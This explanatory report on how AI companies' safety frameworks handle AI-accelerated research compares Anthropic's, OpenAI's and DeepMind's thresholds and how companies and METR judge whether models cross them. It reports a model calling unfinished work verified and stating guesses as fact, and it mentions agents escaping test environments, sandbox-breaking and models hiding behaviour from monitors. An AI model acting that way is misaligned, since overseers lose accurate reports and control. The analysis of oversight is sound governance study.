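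Forecast ranges can extend decades past the median. In December 2025, Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The AI Futures Project explains that computing power and staff will grow more slowly later on, so any progress still needed then will take more years. If AI reaches the milestone before that slowdown, further progress benefits from both rapidly growing inputs and AI's own help with research.

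In the AI Futures Model, simulations that automate coding early also tend to progress faster from there to superintelligence. One reason is that an AI that automates coding easily will probably improve quickly at research taste too. The feedback loop was at least as strong as AI 2027's in 17% of all the December simulations, compared with 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo is not sure this relationship is right, because if coding automation came later, companies would have far more chips for AI researchers to use.

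## How company safety frameworks define the risk

Forecasts of when AI will speed up its own development differ by decades, so the leading companies tie their precautions to what their models can do rather than to dates. They set out these precautions in safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe AI risks. Most frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or other actions. A model reaches one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards against misuse.

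Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI still used version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, to assess its Astra model in September 2026. For Google DeepMind and the smaller developers, the wording below comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compared the 12 published frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

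### Why speed has its own category

A weapons threshold describes what someone could do with a particular model, and the company can test that model for that capability. The harm from faster AI research comes from models that do not exist yet, and it does not require anyone to misuse the current one.

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each risk category, High and the more severe Critical. A model rated High for biological or cyber abilities needs protection against misuse and strong security controls, which make it harder to steal. A model rated High for self-improvement needs only the security controls.

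Acceleration also weakens every other threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its regular evaluations from three months to six. At a progress multiplier of 5, 2.5 years of progress would take six months, so a model could go from clearly harmless to dangerous between two evaluations. Companies also test models before release, but their own researchers may have been using a model for months by then.

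OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Until April 2025, OpenAI treated self-improvement as one part of "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. It then made self-improvement a separate category, because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and impossible to reverse, and because testing for it requires different methods. Measurability is the most doubtful of the five criteria for self-improvement, because existing measures of acceleration disagree so much.

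### Anthropic's change from two thresholds to one

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which Anthropic took to mean making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

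If a model reached the AI R&D-4 level, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with the wrong goals and explained how the company had dealt with them. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this level, and the assessments were more subjective than it liked (Anthropic, 2026).

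Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the lower of the two thresholds and kept only the test of how much AI speeds up progress, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A model that could replace every junior researcher but made progress only 30% faster would have crossed the old AI R&D-4 threshold, but it does not cross the new one. AI that still needs a person at every step might double the pace of progress and so cross the new threshold without having crossed AI R&D-4.

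The new test measures the danger more directly, because it tracks what shortens the time for safety work, but it is harder to apply in advance. A company can test whether a model does a junior researcher's job before putting it to wide use, but it can see a doubled pace only after the model has been working for some time. Anthropic can get around this by judging what it expects to happen. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it did so in November 2026, when it determined on the basis of future models that it had met the threshold.

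Some readers of version 3.0 were unsure what had to double. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic specified that this was the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. By Redwood Research's conversion, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If the threshold had referred to productivity, the median fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported in March would have put the company well past it. Anthropic says the clarification did not significantly change the policy, and the original wording did refer to "AI progress".

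### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

Anthropic commits that, once it crosses the threshold, it will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal in the original roadmap was to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. This would help staff supervise research that moves too fast for them to follow.

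Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It does not treat them as hard commitments and can modify a goal that proves inconvenient, though it accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. The goals can still have an effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early.

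Anthropic no longer requires the affirmative case. It instead recommends that every developer that reaches the threshold provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which may contain some of the same analysis.

An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable". To count as "highly capable", the model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Version 3.2 also lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request an outside review.

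Version 3.0 also added a separate category, high-stakes sabotage, for models with enough access to manipulate how their successors are trained or used. Anthropic commits to describing such models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Separating this risk from that of faster research makes sense, because a model could manipulate its successors even at a company whose research was not accelerating.

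### What became of the commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

The promise had included an exception from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

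Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Models had come close to some thresholds, but nobody could establish whether they had crossed them, so the thresholds had done little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Politicians had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

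Anthropic also argues that a company that paused alone would let less careful developers take the lead. A threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a strong reason not to admit crossing it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because a real pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved governments to act. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their argument shows that the change is more honest better than it shows that the change is safe, since a promise that is embarrassing to break can still make a company more careful.

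Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this does not oblige it to. In November 2026, Anthropic was considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its leading models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI measures this effect against what those researchers could do in 2024, so any AI help they already had then does not count. Researchers made almost exactly this comparison in the poll described earlier, in which 27 of 28 preferred OpenAI's newest model to a human engineer plus a 2024 model.

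If λ is 0.6, doubling the research staff in this way would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI treats this as an early sign of acceleration. By then, it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, concludes that the High threshold is not too high, because models below it are not frightening in this respect.

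A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a whole generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". That pace, for example four weeks per generation, would have to continue for several months.

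OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework, so the length of any halt depends largely on how quickly OpenAI can write the standard and how demanding it is. There is a precedent in another category, cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical, the first such rating for any OpenAI model. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

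OpenAI has since taken a firmer position on full automation. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company rejects fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, suggests what may change. It proposes that all developers use the same series of thresholds, based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Such thresholds limit a model's capability rather than the speed of progress, but they would still constrain speed, because a company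 progressing five times as fast would have to demonstrate its safeguards five times as often.

### Google DeepMind and the other companies

Google DeepMind's framework has two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research, one for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

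The acceleration level does not put a number on "substantially", so it is unclear whether a 30% speed-up like the one in Google DeepMind's own index would count even if it were statistically significant. The cost condition in the automation level is more useful, because a model that could replace a team at 50 times the price would hardly change the pace of research. However, prices for a given ability have been falling so quickly that the condition might delay reaching the threshold by only a year or so.

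Google DeepMind also describes the danger as misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead to others building or spreading powerful AI unsafely. That description fits someone who steals a research model better than it fits Google's own staff doing ordinary work too quickly.

METR found that three other companies had a threshold for AI research. Microsoft covers AI research under "advanced autonomy" and sets the Critical level at a model that can automate the entire research process for a fraction of the cost of human labour. Amazon's threshold is AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks. The coding company Magic would act if a model could replace high-level researchers or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

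Meta considers whether automated AI research could enhance a model's other dangerous abilities, but does not treat that research as a threat in its own right. This covers one route to harm, but not the more general risk that faster research leaves less time for safety work.

The remaining five companies, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, had no such category. The omission matters most at xAI, which trains models meant to compete with the most capable ones. Its framework did cover loss of control, but the threshold was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model could meet that threshold even if it tripled the speed of xAI's research.

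A framework that covers AI-accelerated research may still lack a useful response to it. METR listed Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. Keeping a model from the public may be enough to address weapons risks, but it doesn't stop the model from speeding up AI research inside the company.

### Davidson's proposal

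In 2025 Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's studies of the software feedback loop, proposed a threshold between OpenAI's two levels. Companies would treat it as a warning sign if AI doubled the speed of software progress, and would put protective measures in place once AI tripled it.

Measuring software progress alone largely excludes gains from buying chips faster, but software progress is harder to observe, especially from outside the company.

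The warning sign is meant to give a company time to prepare. Suppose AI's contribution to software progress doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for the gain in coding. Software progress would then rise from twice its old pace to three times in five months, and software would advance about as much in that time as it used to in a year. Five months is long enough to strengthen security or expand existing monitoring, but probably too short to invent a new safety method. A company would therefore need to have chosen and tested most of its protective measures before the warning came.

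### The thresholds compared

The table leaves out companies with no threshold for AI research. "None" means that the threshold describes an ability and sets no pace.

| Threshold | What it measures | Reference period | Multiplier | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | Ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job | None | None | Affirmative case on misalignment risks |
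| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (until February 2026) | Rate of effective scaling | 2018–2024 | 2 | Enhanced safeguards |
| Anthropic since version 3.0 | Pace of overall AI capabilities | 2018–2024 | 2 | Pursue roadmap goals |
| OpenAI High | Help given to each researcher | 2024 | None, but equivalent to one engineer each | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | Superhuman ability as a research scientist | None | None | Halt until Critical safeguards are specified |
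| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | Time per generation of models | 2024 | 5, for several months | The same halt |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | "Substantially" faster | Mitigations |
| Google DeepMind automation | Ability to replace a research team at similar cost | None | None | Mitigations |
| Microsoft Critical | Ability to automate all AI research cheaply | None | "Majorly" faster | Mitigations |
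| Amazon | Ability to replace human researchers | None | None | Appropriate safeguards |
| Magic | Growth of effective compute, or ability to replace senior researchers | None | "Dramatic" acceleration | Strong mitigations |
| Davidson's proposal | Pace of software progress | Earlier pace | 3, with a warning at 2 | Protective measures |

The multipliers are not directly comparable, because some cover only software and others cover all AI progress. The next table converts them with the earlier formula, assuming that hardware keeps improving at its old pace and that software accounts for half to two thirds of progress.

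| Threshold | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | About 1.5 times as fast | About 1.3 |
| Davidson's warning sign | 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic since version 3.0 | 2.5 to 3 | 2 |
| Davidson's threshold | 3 | 2 to 2.3 |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | 7 to 9 | 5 |

Anthropic's and Davidson's thresholds are nearly the same. OpenAI's Critical level is much higher. It roughly matches the initial jump that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation, with a median estimate of an eightfold speed-up in software progress. That is consistent with OpenAI's description of the level as fully automated AI research.

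The different reference periods widen the gap further. Progress in 2024 was probably faster than the average for 2018–2024, since growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled that year. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the average, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up over 2024 is 7.5 times Anthropic's reference pace.

### Whether OpenAI's line comes too late

The main criticism of the Critical level is that too much progress will have happened by the time the lagging indicator confirms it. "Several months" could mean six, and six months at five times the old pace would bring 2.5 years' worth of progress. Even three months would bring 15 months' worth.

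In the worked example near the start, a dangerous ability was 36 months away at the old pace and preparation took 24 months. If progress suddenly became five times as fast, OpenAI would confirm the acceleration after six months. The remaining six months' worth of progress would then take about five weeks at the new pace. Preparation would still need 18 months unless AI had sped it up too.

A gradual acceleration makes the problem worse. If the multiplier rose steadily from 1 to 5 over a year, that year would produce three years of progress. Another six months at full speed would bring the total to 5.5 years of progress in 18 months, all before the lagging indicator triggered the required halt.

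Anthropic's threshold would have the same problem to a lesser degree if the company waited to observe a full year at double speed. AI would then be one year ahead of where the old pace would have taken it, compared with two years ahead after six months at OpenAI's fivefold pace.

Other provisions in OpenAI's framework could apply sooner. The leading indicator might identify a superhuman research agent before progress speeds up. The High level requires better security much earlier. A model that becomes dangerous at hacking or biology should also cross the thresholds for those abilities, as Astra did for cybersecurity, no matter how fast it was developed.

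Each of these is only a partial answer. Millions of competent AI researchers could make progress five times as fast, even if none of them were superhuman. Better security prevents theft but does not slow the company down. The thresholds for hacking and biology work only if OpenAI tests often enough to keep up, and they do not cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

A high threshold nevertheless has a good case behind it when the response is to halt development. Measurements of pace are imprecise, and METR put Anthropic's recent multiplier anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A company that had to stop at 2 might do so because of a statistical error, while a fivefold speed-up would be hard to mistake. New training methods can also produce a temporary burst of progress, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024. Requiring progress to be sustained for several months avoids halting development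 because of such a burst.

A low threshold that triggers a drastic response also encourages a company to find reasons why it has not crossed the threshold, which was one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its framework. A halt delays useful products and safety research that depends on strong models, and it may let a competitor with no threshold take the lead.

These arguments justify reserving a halt for a large acceleration, but they do not justify requiring nothing new between overall multipliers of about 1.3 and 5, a range in which the time for safety work could shrink by almost three quarters. An extra level near 2 could require closer monitoring, more frequent tests and outside review, which would be far less disruptive than a halt if the alarm were false. Anthropic sets a threshold in about the right place but attaches goals it can revise, while OpenAI attaches a much stronger response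 to a threshold that may be reached too late for the response to help.

### How European and Californian rules treat the category

European and Californian rules both require large developers to plan for severe risks, but neither treats faster AI research as a separate kind of harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes self-improvement, and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, as possible sources of loss of control.

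Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers for each of these risks, including at least one that their models have not reached. For loss of control, the tiers could measure how well a model escapes supervision. If a company's research became five times as fast while people still controlled every model, the speed alone would not fit the code's description of loss of control, even though society would have far less time to prepare for the results.

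California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Faster research could make any of these more likely, but it is not itself an incident, and the law leaves developers to decide whether to set a threshold for it.

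OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both sets of rules, follows their categories. It places self-improvement under loss of control, with three tiers that describe how capable, independent and deceptive a model is. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from monitoring. None of the tiers refers to the pace of progress. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight, even though much of the research that could speed up AI progress happens with internal models.

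OpenAI's fivefold threshold is in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it uses for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI designates a separate document as its framework under California's law, so its commitment to halt development at the Critical level appears to be voluntary. Anthropic similarly covers its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Williams and Freund. To enforce a limit on acceleration, a regulator would therefore probably have to write one into the rules.

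## How companies judge whether a model has crossed the threshold

A capability threshold takes effect only when somebody decides that a model has crossed it. The companies make that decision themselves and explain it in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic also explains its decisions in Risk Reports.

Anthropic checks two conditions, and meeting either one crosses its current threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean that the pace doubles, and that the cause is probably related to automated research.

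To decide whether a model meets these conditions, companies use set tasks, staff surveys, capability trends and the judgement of people who work with the model. During 2026 the set tasks became nearly useless for this purpose, and companies came to rely on the other three.

### Why passing a test proves little

Anthropic designed its older tests to rule out a capability. Any model that could dramatically speed up AI research should be able to make slow code run much faster, so a model that fails at this is probably far from the threshold. Passing doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, because it may be excellent at speeding up code but poor at deciding which project to drop. Once all models pass, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model just above the pass mark from one that could run a whole research team.

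Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, includes these results:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Pass mark | Human work the mark represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level chip code | 431 times faster | 300 times | 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | 5.3 | 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 70 times faster | 4 times | 4 to 8 hours |
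| Training a four-legged robot | 29.5 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler | 85% of complex tests | 90% | 40 hours |

In principle, failing one test is enough to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. But Mythos 5 missed the pass mark on the compiler test by only five percentage points, and Anthropic no longer bases its judgments on these tests.

A company can also underestimate a model by relying on its average score. On the language model task, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speed-up, compared with 51-fold for the older Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

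Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, from faults that its engineers once had to diagnose. The model receives the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at the time and has to find the cause. Another model then compares its answer with what the engineers found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 estimates that a model able to replace the company's research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. CoBench is closer to real work than the older tests but, like them, can only rule a capability out.

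### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 people

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the threshold was still the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to say with confidence. Most of its tests were already saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

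METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely".

Five people initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim. Following up only on the worrying answers could also bias the result, since people may feel pressure to say the risk is low.

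METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original report. A company assessing a model before release can't have evidence from public use.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

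In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed against the new threshold of doubling the pace of progress. Its abilities were above the previous trend, as they would be at the start of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model". The remaining evidence was mostly trend data, which Anthropic called noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which it called subjective.

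Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, so it could clear Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because they were less capable. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview and needed a new assessment. Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold either, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff.

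To support this judgement, Anthropic had Claude look for failures in 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or verified when it was not. In one case, it called a software release healthy after checking for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated.

These failures are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace the research staff. They are much weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace of progress, because researchers can gain a lot from an assistant that occasionally makes bad mistakes. To judge whether the pace had doubled, Anthropic relied on unpublished internal measures and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the index, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview about two months earlier. Anthropic interpreted this as the old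 trend continuing after a single jump, and as inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

The scores could not support such a firm conclusion. If the index normally rises about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI's version does, it should rise 2.3 points in two months at that pace and 4.7 at double the pace. The difference between those two gains is smaller than the margin of error on either model's score, which is roughly 3 to 4 points.

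In its August Risk Report, Anthropic again rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before because, besides the saturated tests, it now saw early signs of a possible acceleration. On 1 September it decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, for the same two reasons it had given for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench and was close to the recent trend on the index. Anthropic thought the jump at Mythos Preview had been a one-time event, but warned that its indicators would be slow to show a very recent acceleration.

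### Two announcements about Mythos 5.2

Ten weeks later, Anthropic changed its view of the trend. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that a change of slope now explained the scores better than a one-time jump. It estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Zinner reports that Anthropic still did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

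Mowshowitz rejects that verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had recalculated the trend 100 times, and 32 of the results showed progress at least twice as fast as before. He argues that a company with such results cannot rule out a doubling.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence if only the acceleration caused by AI counts. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Under the 1.88 estimate, AI alone would therefore account for a multiplier of about 1.7. AI's part would reach 2 only if overall progress were 2.25 times as fast, and 2.25 is near the top of Anthropic's range.

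But Anthropic's policy can also cover the whole acceleration if automated research is its likely cause. The comparison period also matters, because Anthropic's trend line starts with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, whereas the threshold refers to progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress in the trend line's early years was 7% faster than in that period, an estimate of 1.88 would become 2.

On 10 November, the day after the card's date, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, since its policy covers both observed and expected acceleration. An earlier version of the filing had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be right, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's future research.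 Some observers thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra had reached that view after reading her colleagues' report on the company.

### OpenAI's index

OpenAI combines several self-improvement evaluations into a single score, the RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement). The evaluations cover work such as finding faults in research systems, optimising chip code and training recipes, running machine learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9%, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026).

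Huxiu notes that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score of 57.9% therefore does not mean that the model passed 57.9% of the tasks or is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. Without the weights, outsiders can't tell whether the 16-point gain came from broad improvement or from a large gain on a few heavily weighted tasks.

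The index measures how well a model contributes to AI research, but not whether an improved model is better at producing the next improvement. Weco AI tried to measure this with its ignition test, described earlier, but the result was inconclusive. The index also does not measure how fast OpenAI's research is moving. None of OpenAI's thresholds refers to the index, so a score alone cannot show that a model has crossed one.

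GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, for cybersecurity, was OpenAI's first in any category, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were below that level for self-improvement. The company's internal records suggest that by the time of GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, its models were above the High level for self-improvement but well below Critical. Almost all the researchers in its poll preferred the newest model to a human engineer, which is close to the definition of High. But agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks, and OpenAI's capability index was rising at far less than five times its earlier rate. This is an inference, not OpenAI's own rating, and a preference poll of 28 people is weak evidence that the models were above High.

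### Google DeepMind's verdict

Google DeepMind most recently judged the risk from faster AI research to be low for now, in the October assessment of Gemini 4 Argon described earlier. The apparent speed-up in the company's internal index was not statistically significant.

A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the measurement is imprecise. If a company clears every model unless it can prove an acceleration, a noisier index makes its models look safer. A more cautious rule would clear a model only if the top of its plausible range is below the threshold. Mythos 5.2 would have failed that test, since its range went up to 2.28.

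### A survey result of 4 and a threshold of 2

The median respondent to Anthropic's March survey reported an uplift of 4. A company whose staff report the same figure may or may not have crossed a threshold set at a doubling of overall progress, because the uplift staff report is not a measure of overall progress.

A company first has to check whether the reported uplift is real. It has to consider who answered the survey, whether they could still judge how long the work would take without AI, and whether they counted projects they would otherwise have skipped. Then it needs to know how tightly computing power limits its research and how much of its progress comes from software. The table uses Redwood Research's conversion, in which a lower exponent means computing power is a tighter limit.

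| Real uplift | Exponent | Software's share of progress | Pace of overall progress | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | Two thirds | 1.76 | No |
| 4 | 0.7 | Two thirds | 2.09 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | Half | 1.57 | No |
| 2 | 0.55 | Two thirds | 1.31 | No |
| 6 | 0.55 | Two thirds | 2.12 | Yes |

All of these rows are plausible for a company whose staff report an uplift of 4. If the middle exponent is right and software accounts for two thirds of progress, the real uplift would have to be about 5.3 to double the pace of progress.

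The company also has to check the reference period. Uplift compares research with AI to research without it, so it fits a threshold based on years when AI gave researchers little help. If the reference year is 2024, when many researchers already used AI, part of the uplift already existed that year and should not count. The table also assumes that hardware improves at the same rate as in the reference period. If the company is buying chips more slowly than it did then, overall progress may not double even in the second and last rows. If it is buying them faster, progress may double with much less help from AI, and someone has to decide how much of the acceleration to attribute to automation.

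A single survey can't show whether the speed-up will last, so the company also needs several months of capability scores. It can use those scores to check the survey too. If staff report an uplift that should have doubled the rate of progress, but the scores are rising only slightly faster than before, either the survey or the conversion from uplift to progress is probably wrong.

Finally, the company has to know whether its policy counts expected progress. If the first row is correct and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, the uplift would pass 5.3 in less than three months. The company could truthfully report on the same day that it had not doubled the pace of progress and that it expected to do so before its next Risk Report.

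### Who checks the verdicts

METR has done most of the outside checking of Anthropic's verdicts on research automation.

| Model | What METR had to work with | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's report, an unpublished supplement and answers to its questions | The risk was very low, but the report did not establish this |
| Mythos 5 | The model, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and a little internal information | Probably unable to fully automate projects lasting several weeks |
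| Mythos 5.1 | Ten working days with the model, 212 benchmark scores and an interview with a researcher | Probably not enough for full automation or drastic acceleration |
| Mythos 5.2 | An early version that was better at AI research than the released one | Unlikely to fully automate Anthropic's research |

METR said it was uncertain about the last three conclusions. Most of this work did not check the verdict itself. METR stated that its tests of Mythos 5.1 were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold, and its conclusion about Mythos 5.2 concerns full automation, which is much harder to reach than a doubled pace. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the British government's AISI and a group called Frontier Design also tested Mythos 5.2 before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed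 outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

Critics object that companies judge their own models and have a lot of money at stake in the result. The best evidence for this objection is METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic. METR compared the public version of the August Risk Report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

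METR is not fully independent of the companies either. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's entire review of Opus 4.6, though METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, which limits the company's control over who reviews it.

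The companies can reply that only they have the necessary data, such as the scores of unreleased models, and that publishing everything could help competitors. McCandlish made the point about competitors when he defended the cuts to METR's report. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the threshold, according to ETV Bharat.

This is a good reason for companies to supply the evidence, but not for them to have the final say on what it means. METR's study shows that outsiders can examine confidential data and publish an estimate with a range. They could also publish a judgment on whether a model has crossed the threshold without revealing which training methods caused the speed-up.

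The harder problem is that a review as deep as METR's, if done for each model, would often be out of date before it was finished. METR's study took 11 weeks, and only ten weeks separated Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with permanent access could instead follow the company's overall pace and give a verdict whenever that pace changed, including between releases.

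## Incidents, pauses and proposals to limit the pace

In 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of the closed environments where the company was testing and training them. OpenAI paused some of its work in response. By December, company leaders, researchers and politicians had proposed many ways to slow AI research or control it better. The incidents matter for research automation because similar agents, running on similar computers, now do much of the research at AI companies.

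### The break-in at Hugging Face

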